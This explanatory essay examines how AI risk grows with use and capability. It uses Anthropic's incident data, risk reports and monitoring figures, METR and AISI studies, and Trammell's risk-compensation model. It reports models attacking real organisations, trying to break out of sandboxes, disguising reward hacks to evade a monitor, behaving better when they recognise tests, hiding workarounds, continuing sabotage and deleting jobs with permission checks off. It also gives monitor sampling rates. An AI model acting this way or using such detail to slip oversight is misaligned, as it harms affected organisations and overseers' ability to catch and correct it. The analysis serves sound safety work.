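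Anthropic's results give this some support. The company removed training exercises that rewarded cheating and added others that teach good behaviour, and its next models did much better than Mythos 5. The table shows results from the simulated hacking exercise and from tests of whether a model would try to break out of its restricted environment, with the models in Anthropic's order.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to break out |
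|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The progress on breaking out is impressive, but the hacking results are less reassuring because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6. A new model can also be much worse than the ones before it, as Mythos 5 was. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the faulty reasoning behind the incidents, so it can't be sure that its training changes explain the improvement.

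A central repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Neither of the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions. A fault that causes one failure in 10,000 uses can therefore do harm for months if nobody recognises the failures.

If everyone used the same model, there would be fewer faults than if people used many different ones, but each fault would reach everyone. Suppose each model is built independently and has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault. With one model, there is a 1 percent chance that all users are exposed. With ten equally popular models, the chance that at least one has a fault rises to 9.6 percent, but each fault reaches only a tenth of users. Ten models are safer if the harm is recoverable, because most users can carry on while the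 faulty model's developer repairs it. If one faulty model is enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe, using ten is almost ten times as dangerous.

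## Whether protection improves as fast as capability and use

Repairing every copy of a model at once keeps total risk down only if developers find and fix faults faster than use and capability grow.

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If the risk per user had stayed the same, the expected number of harms would have risen twelvefold. To keep that number level, OpenAI would have had to cut the risk per user to a twelfth, or by a little more than half every year for three years. If each person also sent three times as many requests, the risk per request would have had to fall to 1/36 of its starting level.

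Agents are harder to count, but Anthropic has estimated how much work it gives them. It said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Nathan Calvin lists this figure among his criticisms of the company, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate, so it may be off by a lot. But if it is roughly right, and the total amount of work stayed the same, agents now lead more than 26 times as much of it as in February.

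Capability has grown quickly too. METR tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, which is roughly 17-fold growth a year. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. AISI later put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, which is about sevenfold growth a year. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level, so these data can't show whether the trend has changed since the spring.

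A sevenfold longer horizon changes what people let a model do, though it doesn't make the model seven times as dangerous. Someone who gives an agent ten minutes of work usually checks the result before much can go wrong, but an agent with a two-day task may make hundreds of decisions before anyone checks. If the agent is equally likely to go wrong at each decision and people check only the finished work, the chance of an unnoticed failure grows with the length of the task.

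Anthropic has told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies list many risks in investor filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks this outcome is.

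### How much safeguards have improved

Some kinds of misbehaviour have become much rarer, such as attempts to break out in Anthropic's tests. But in the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 1.6 times as often as Opus 4.6. A company that put Mythos 5.1 in similar situations twelve times as often as Opus 4.6 should expect about 19 times as many severely harmful runs.

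Safeguards against deliberate misuse have become stronger too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that its experts took minutes to discover a general way around one model's safeguards but several hours for a model of the next generation, an estimated fortyfold increase. The experts still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

Making an attack take 40 times the effort may stop most casual attackers but hardly any determined ones, so the number of attacks won't necessarily fall by a factor of 40. Once someone publishes a working method, others can copy it in minutes.

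Safeguards can also lapse. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Even short lapses can sharply limit how much a safeguard reduces risk. If a filter cuts risk a hundredfold when it works but is off for one month in twelve, it cuts the year's risk only about elevenfold. Making the filter ten times more effective when it works would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the month when it is off.

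A safeguard that works today may fail against a more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of the monitor that watches for misbehaviour during training. In the test, the monitor reliably caught about 90 percent of *reward hacks*, tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to disguise tricks that the monitor had caught. With one attempt at each, the model made some harder to detect, but none fell below the threshold for a severe warning. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40 percent of the tricks below that threshold.

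Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train models to evade this monitor. Still, a developer whose models keep improving would have to improve the monitor to keep catching the same share of tricks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* also reports that, according to the company's filing, its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

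### Safety research by AI agents

Protection might keep pace more easily if AI did much of the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI's ability to do such research on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed ways to retrain a small open-weight model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to improve their next attempt, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

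The agents reduced all ten problems. For each one, their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate experiment, agents reduced all ten problems together in a model with 72 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents than by researchers.

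A method's "mitigated" score is the share it closes of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect result, so some failures can remain. If a benchmark counts the share of safe answers, closing half the gap halves the failure rate. To offset a twelvefold rise in use, a method would have to close about 92 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent), and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some secretly used benchmark data.

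The study is good evidence that agents can speed up work on failures that researchers already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence that they can help with failures that have no benchmark, such as the break-ins of 2026, which Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't predicted. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks without clear right answers, where people struggle to check the work. Agents could then make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even without trying to deceive anyone, and the developer would wrongly believe that its next model was safe.

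The same agents can also make models more capable. If they double the speed of both safety and capability research, danger may still grow faster than protection, and it would do so sooner. They help protection catch up only if they speed up safety research more than capability research, or if developers choose to give them more safety research to do.

### Why the best-aligned model can be the riskiest

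Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the best-aligned the company had released, by a significant margin, but also as the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk.

Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide. She is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs and follow her to more dangerous places, so they may face more danger overall.

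Suppose a company's old model does something seriously harmful in 3 of every 100,000 unattended tasks, and its new model does so in 1. The company trusts the new model more, so it raises the number of unattended tasks from 100,000 a month to 500,000. Harmful actions then rise from three a month to five. If the new model is also better at getting around restrictions, half of its harmful actions might do lasting damage, compared with a fifth before. Cases of lasting damage would then rise from 0.6 a month to 2.5, even though the new model takes harmful actions in a third as many tasks per 100,000.

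Anthropic reports changes of each kind for Mythos Preview, but its figures can't be multiplied together. The rate of bad behaviour mostly fell. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version attempted destructive actions in 0.3 percent of cases in one test and was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in another. In company use, it was dishonest about its workarounds or tried to hide them in fewer than two in a million responses. At that rate, a billion responses could include nearly 2,000 such cases.

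Use and capability both grew. Staff gave the model wider access than earlier models had and checked on it less often, and its skill at programming and hacking made it better at working around obstacles. Anthropic also tested whether the model could carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned at length, it succeeded in 3.8 percent of attempts, up from about zero for earlier models.

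The worst incidents involved early versions of Mythos Preview, which staff were already using widely and some outside customers had tried. Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't known how risky the model was when it first deployed the model internally. It then added training exercises that penalised actions such as gaining unauthorised access or deleting things to get past an obstacle, and it counts these exercises among its most effective fixes. So protection improved during one model's development, but only after people had started using the model for real work.

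Average behaviour can also hide exceptions. An outside partner gave an early version of the model a research project that an AI had already begun to sabotage in small ways. The early version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

Anthropic concluded that it must improve its safeguards faster, since a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably pose more risk. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this level of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

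### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk moved in the same direction. The first appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models in use that summer.

| Date | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
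| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Low |

The summary of the June report originally rated the risk "low", but Anthropic corrected this to match the body of the report. The ratings aren't perfectly comparable because Bowman and colleagues considered actions that contribute to catastrophes in 2025, while the April report covered the broader category of "significantly harmful outcomes".

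According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic raised its risk rating in August because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. At least one of the break-ins happened in January, before the February and April ratings, so the increase may partly correct earlier optimism. That isn't reassuring, because the company's safeguards had been weaker than it thought. In October, METR researchers reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to thezvi's summary, they agreed that the risk is low but questioned the methodology.

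The company's own estimate of risk went up while it was working hard on safety and many measures of its models' behaviour were improving. The ratings are in words, so they can't show whether risk doubled or rose tenfold.

In April, Anthropic also said its rating would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The actual total risk also depends on developers with weaker safeguards.

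### Whether any developer has a path to low risk

The first version of the April report said that Anthropic would have to accelerate its progress to keep risks low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so." Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, publicly disagreed. He doesn't think Anthropic or anyone else has such a path if AI develops as fast as the company expects.

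Greenblatt used "achievable path" to mean one with more than a 10 percent chance of keeping the existential risk that Anthropic imposes below 2 percent, as a reasonable evaluator would estimate that risk in advance. He also thinks Anthropic will probably avoid causing a catastrophe. These views are consistent, because even a company that imposes a 20 percent risk, ten times his limit, will probably avoid one.

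A limit of 2 percent over five years, spread evenly, is about 0.034 percent a month. That is roughly a thirtieth of the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent per company per month. But if three companies each imposed a 2 percent risk, the total would still be nearly 6 percent.

Anthropic replied that it had meant only the specific alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview, and it revised the report. In the revision, it claims there is an achievable path to significant improvement on those failures. It sees no fundamental barrier to keeping risks low at current and near-future capability levels, but says success is "far from guaranteed".

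The correction makes the report more accurate but doesn't resolve Greenblatt's objection. A company can reduce every kind of failure it knows about while total risk rises, because a more capable model may fail in new ways.

Greenblatt's 10 percent is a judgement, though, rather than a figure derived from data. His claim also depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic builds very powerful AI within about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether such systems could take over consequential work that quickly. A slower pace would also leave more time for safety research. If automated researchers proved good at problems that are hard to measure, the case for a path would be stronger even without a slowdown.

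### When safer models are used more boldly

People often use a system more once it becomes safer, which economists call *risk compensation*. In a 1975 study, Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

Suppose a developer halves the risk per use. If use stays the same, total risk also halves. If the improvement leads people to use the model 50 percent more, total risk falls by only a quarter. If use doubles, total risk stays the same, and if use triples, total risk rises by 50 percent.

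Anthropic says it came to use Mythos Preview broadly, often with less human involvement, because the model had proved so reliable. People at the company still review all of Claude's critical work, and Anthropic counts this review among its protections against sabotage. But it expects to rely on such checks less as models improve.

It may seem that a sensible developer would never let extra use cancel the entire gain. Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* (2024) show how it can happen. In his model, outsiders do an amount of safety work, S, and an AI laboratory then decides how capable a system to build and how widely to deploy it, which he combines into a single number, C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If the laboratory avoids one, it gains C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to maximise

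e^(−C/S) · (C + k).

Increasing C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The laboratory keeps increasing C until these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, it builds nothing.

If k is zero, the laboratory chooses C = S, and the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent, no matter how much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, more safety work can lower the chance of survival. The table uses k = 1 and compares a laboratory that always keeps C at 1, one that chooses C freely, and one that can't raise C above 3.

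| Safety work (S) | Survival if C stays at 1 | Survival if the laboratory chooses C freely | Survival if it chooses C up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 78% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 41% | 74% |
| 40 | 98% | 38% | 93% |

In the top row, AI is so dangerous that a laboratory with a choice doesn't build it. Safety work makes it worth building, so the laboratory builds it and creates a risk that wasn't there before. Trammell points out that aviation began in much the same way. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

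The last column shows why safer planes eventually did save lives. Once airlines were flying about as fast and as often as anyone wanted, they had little to gain from taking more risk, so further safety improvements mostly reduced accidents. Risk compensation is strongest when fear of an accident holds people back. Trammell's example is NASCAR, where driving slightly faster can win a race and the evidence for compensation is especially strong.

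Trammell doesn't claim that the model describes AI, and he chose its survival formula for simplicity. He notes that many later studies of cars and other products found little or no compensation. He expects compensation usually to cancel only part of the safety gain, partly because people take time to change their behaviour. In 2024, he also thought that safety concerns weren't restraining AI companies much, so better safeguards had little restraint to remove.

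He expected this to change, and it has. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model doesn't yet meet its safety standards. A safeguard that fixed the problem would make the model safer but would also lead OpenAI to release it, so total risk could rise even if the safeguard worked as intended. Improving the safeguards on a model that is already widely used adds less new use, because the company isn't holding back much.

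Some safety work could avoid the problem. A government could limit C directly, which would turn the free choice in the table into the capped one. Tests can also make a company more cautious if they reveal more danger than it expected. One commenter on Trammell's notes argued that much technical safety work already does this, by helping people agree on how large the risk is.

Compensation does the most harm when a developer overestimates its safeguards. Suppose that in Trammell's model S is 4 but the developer believes it is 8, perhaps because nobody noticed an error by automated researchers. The developer then sets C at 7 instead of 3, and the chance of survival falls from 47 to 17 percent.

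## Whether total risk can be measured

A developer that overestimates how well its safeguards work can take on far more risk than it intends, so it needs a way to check them. The most direct check is to run a model many times and count the failures.

### What a clean record shows

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). That chance drops to 5 percent when np reaches about 3. Passing all n tests therefore rules out failure rates above 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

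A thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below one in a billion, the figure US aviation uses per flight-hour, takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one fails. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day handles three billion in three days. A company that runs an agent a million times a day would need more than eight years, and would probably have replaced the model long before then.

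The amount of testing required also grows with planned use. To be 95 percent confident that the next N uses carry less than a 1 percent chance of any failure, a developer needs about 300N tests without a failure. If it expects a million agent runs next month, it must first complete about 300 million test runs without a failure.

History provides an even smaller sample. Nearly four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without an AI catastrophe, which by this method rules out only hazard rates above about 0.78 a year, equivalent to a 54 percent chance of catastrophe each year. There are good reasons to think the hazard was much lower, but they come from knowing what the models could do rather than from the lack of a catastrophe so far.

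Aircraft engineers face the same problem, and they break the risk into parts instead of flying three billion test hours. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, each needs a failure rate of only about 1 in 32,000 per hour to bring the joint rate down to one in a billion. Roughly 95,000 hours of testing without a failure will show that a system meets its rate. Developers can test AI safeguards separately too, but multiplying the results works only if the safeguards fail independently. Anthropic's monitor missed most of Mythos 5's intrusion because it accepted the same mistaken reasoning as the agent.

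### When a model can recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it recognises 99 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 million of three billion clean runs would then provide information about its ordinary behaviour, so the runs would show that its failure rate is below one in 10 million, not one in a billion. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can show how rarely it fails in use. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues needs fewer tests but relies on the same assumption.

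Anthropic has produced a model like this on purpose. According to thezvi, researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat. When they presented the task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the test rewarded not cheating. Presenting the task this way made no significant difference to the model before that training. The experiment shows that training can make a model's test results look much better than its behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that released models behave this way.

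Tests can also overstate risk, if a model does harm because it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked a real organisation. But Anthropic says its actions were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it believed the attack was real.

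Developers rely heavily on this written reasoning to detect bad intentions. Anthropic found that it had accidentally let the reasoning influence the scores in some of its training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The error affected an estimated 0.2 percent of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. Several times, the company believed it had removed nearly all such errors, then found more.

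### How Anthropic adds up misalignment risk

Since testing alone can't establish that a catastrophe is very unlikely, a company has to combine tests with other evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the most developed attempt at this. It defines risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from all *misaligned computations*. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Anthropic can't count them all, because the definition includes computations that nobody can observe.

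The company instead divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. The rest is unknown and severe, and is either pervasive or context-dependent (limited to narrow conditions). The total is

R = Σ Pᵢ · Hᵢ · Uᵢ,

where P is the probability that each kind occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic rates these in words.

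| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | – | Low |

Only the ratings for known misalignment start from direct observation. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but none of the cases was a catastrophe. That evidence was incomplete, because the company hadn't yet reviewed the records of AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets.

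The evidence against pervasive misalignment is indirect. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it, and when researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was obvious. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic relies mostly on its experience and its judgement that current models would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe. thezvi finds these arguments weak, although he thinks the conclusion is probably true for now.

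Most of the ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to plan and act against their overseers without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The claim is based on tests in which models do poorly at hiding their reasoning and actions, but a model with strong covert capabilities might also hide them during those tests.

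### Checking the monitors

The share of harm that safeguards miss is easier to check with numbers. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to try something harmful many times before it succeeded, and that monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. The company publishes how much of its internal traffic the monitors sample, so anyone can work out how many attempts it would take for the monitors to probably catch one. The table treats each kind of traffic separately and assumes random sampling.

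| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Attempts needed for a 95% chance that a monitor sees one |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with possible impact, from the most common coding tools | 25% | 11 |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

Anthropic also monitors every output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, so some of its coverage is much better than the table suggests. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blog's commentary, finds that the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all involved traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

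A monitor can also review an attempt without flagging it. Anthropic filters the alerts a second time, which reduces false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the real ones. If half the real alerts disappear this way, a model can make about twice as many attempts before someone notices. These monitors review actions afterwards, so they can't stop an action that does irreversible harm.

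In one incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

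The factors in Anthropic's formula are also hard to estimate separately. thezvi objects to the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic's monitors and tests would already have missed it, so they would be less likely to stop the harm.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. Without them, the chance of severe misalignment is 0.1 percent and safeguards miss 10 percent of the harm. With them, the chance is 20 percent and safeguards miss 90 percent. Multiplying the average probability of misalignment by the average share of harm missed gives about 0.03 percent. The correct answer is 0.19 percent, nearly six times higher, because safeguards are weakest when misalignment is most likely.

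### What the estimate leaves out

The August assessment covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2 that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It addresses whether these models might corrupt later ones, for example by altering their training data, but it doesn't estimate the risk from later models themselves. A low rating for today's models may not apply to later ones.

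Some kinds of harm are missing too. The misalignment section excludes honest mistakes and careless code, but thezvi points out that much of the damage in the events leading to the Hugging Face attack was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Cyberattacks have no risk rating of their own, even though cyber incidents led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating.

Anthropic focuses on eight ways that misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code or escaping with its own weights. It argues that this list is sufficient. But it designed its defences against those eight dangers, so good results against them are weak evidence about dangers it hasn't thought of. A fairer test would be to have outsiders write a list in secret, then check how well the existing defences cover it.

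For total risk, the largest omission is other developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers them only by assuming that their models and practices are like Anthropic's own. The closest thing to a joint assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study limited to one month and to misalignment risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

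### What reviewers found

Outside reviewers can tell whether a company's evidence supports its risk rating. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1 percent.

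Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50 percent, and the fifth never answered directly. METR also noted that AI could greatly speed up research before fully replacing researchers, if people set the direction and AI did the rest. METR accepted the "very low" rating because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated research.

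The August report has had less outside scrutiny, though METR researchers reviewed its misalignment section in October. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but hadn't done so when the report came out.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it review a draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review called the misalignment section candid but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also said that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but the review can't help establish that Claude models lack covert capabilities, since a model with them could also write a misleading review.

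### Exposure that nobody counted

A company that has measured its safeguards perfectly can still badly misjudge its total risk, because it may not know where they are running. During the lapse mentioned earlier, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't cover any traffic on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably still have been hired.

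The setting that turned off the filters also disabled logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic's logs therefore contained no warnings from this traffic, whether or not anyone had asked for dangerous help.

Suppose, for example, that the company's other products handled 10 billion exchanges over the same period. If one exchange in 10 million was a serious request for help with a weapon, and the filters let through 1 percent of those, people would have received about 10 dangerous answers. At the same rate, the contractors would have made about 13 such requests with no filter to stop them. Leaving out the contractors' 1.3 percent of the traffic would then miss more than half of the dangerous answers.

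If contractors were a tenth as likely as other users to make such requests, the gap would add only about one. So the company needs to know who its users are as well as how many exchanges they have.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors and its staff had sent on these platforms. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from contractors deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and building a weapon would probably take sustained help.

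This is fairly reassuring about the past but weaker evidence about the future, because the danger comes from people and one person can produce thousands of exchanges. Finding no attackers among 50,000 workers, even with a perfect search, shows only that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 such workers are attackers.

The February report rated the risk of known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low without accounting for the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low, and The Next Web reports that the company now thinks other similar gaps are more likely. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks.

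It may be possible to estimate how many unknown weaknesses there are, even though nobody can list them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. The same method could be used for weaknesses. If a company knows of 10 and an independent tester finds five, four of them already known, there are probably about 12 or 13 in all. If only one of the five was already known, the estimate rises to 50. A METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system for three weeks found several new weaknesses, which suggests there are more to find, though none of the new ones were as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

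### Adding different risks together

In August, Anthropic rated four dangers as "low" risk: misalignment, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of these weapons. thezvi notes that "low" has no strict definition. If it meant anything up to 1 percent a year, four independent risks could add up to nearly 4 percent a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that other developers often have no rule for judging such a total either.

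Even within the misalignment section, the ratings are hard to combine. Anthropic rates the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned as low, and the risk from misalignment that arises naturally as very low. The total risk can't be smaller than either part, so it must be at least low. Yet Anthropic says its arguments probably support an overall rating of very low, and that it chose "low" because of uncertainty.

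The risks also overlap. Anthropic treats sabotage by an AI model as serious partly because it could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by half. Suppose the chance of those catastrophes is 2 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance of sabotage that raises it to 3 percent. The total chance of catastrophe is then 2.1 percent. Adding the 10 percent to the 2 percent would count every act of sabotage as a catastrophe, while a company that left sabotage out would underestimate the total by 0.1 percentage points.

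Adding harms of different kinds is even harder. An AI-driven shift in power between countries and a pandemic have no natural common unit, so anyone who combines them has to decide how bad each would be. Companies can estimate probabilities, but they have no special authority to make that decision for everyone else.

### Confidence in the argument itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, argues that company safety frameworks imply a confidence that nobody can justify. The February ratings give this some support. Anthropic called one risk very low based on a survey that couldn't distinguish a tiny chance from a 40 percent chance. It called another risk very low while its filters were off for 50,000 people.

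A very low risk estimate is especially sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Suppose the estimated risk of catastrophe is 0.01 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed and the risk is really 1 percent. The overall risk estimate is then about 0.11 percent, 11 times the original estimate. More tests of the model won't reduce the overall risk estimate much unless they also make a flaw in the reasoning less likely.

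Anthropic can answer that it allowed for uncertainty when it raised its misalignment rating. thezvi agrees that uncertainty alone would justify the increase, although he leans towards "medium". But admitting uncertainty doesn't fully answer MIRI, because a company that keeps building more powerful models is acting as though the risk it can't measure is small enough.

### What rough estimates can decide

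One response to poor risk estimates is to track quantities that are easier to count. One proposed proxy for total risk multiplies the computing power that AI systems use by their autonomy and their reach. For example, autonomy could be measured as the hours an agent works between human checks, and reach as the number of outside systems it can change.

A company's agents might use 1,000 chips, work for one hour between checks and be able to change 50 systems. If a year later they use 4,000 chips, work for three hours between checks and can change 100 systems, the proxy has risen 24-fold (4 × 3 × 2). Even if the company's safeguards have cut the risk per unit of this activity to a fifth, its total risk has grown nearly fivefold.

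The proxy could be added up across developers, unlike risk ratings in words. But it shows only how risk might be changing, not whether it started at one in a million or one in ten. It also gives a careful company and a careless one the same score, and there is no evidence that danger is proportional to any of the three quantities. If regulators limited the product of these quantities, companies might cut the number of systems an agent can reach while letting it do more damage in each.

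A direct estimate can be useful even when it is very uncertain. Anthropic roughly estimates the chance that a well-resourced group designs, builds and uses a new biological weapon. Its totals match what those estimates imply for ten such groups.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A group tries to develop the weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases it within a decade | 5% | 20% |
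| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten groups | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The high estimate is 400 times the low one and might still be too low. thezvi thinks the figures for use are far too small and points out that the steps aren't independent, because more groups will try if AI makes success more likely. If AI doubled the chance of success and twice as many groups tried as a result, the risk would quadruple.

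Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If COVID-19 cost $20 trillion, the expected damage is about $1 billion a year on the low estimate and $400 billion on the high one. A safeguard that halved the risk for $100 million a year would be worth buying on either estimate. If it cost $10 billion a year, it would be worth buying only if the true risk was well above the low estimate, so better measurement would help with that decision.

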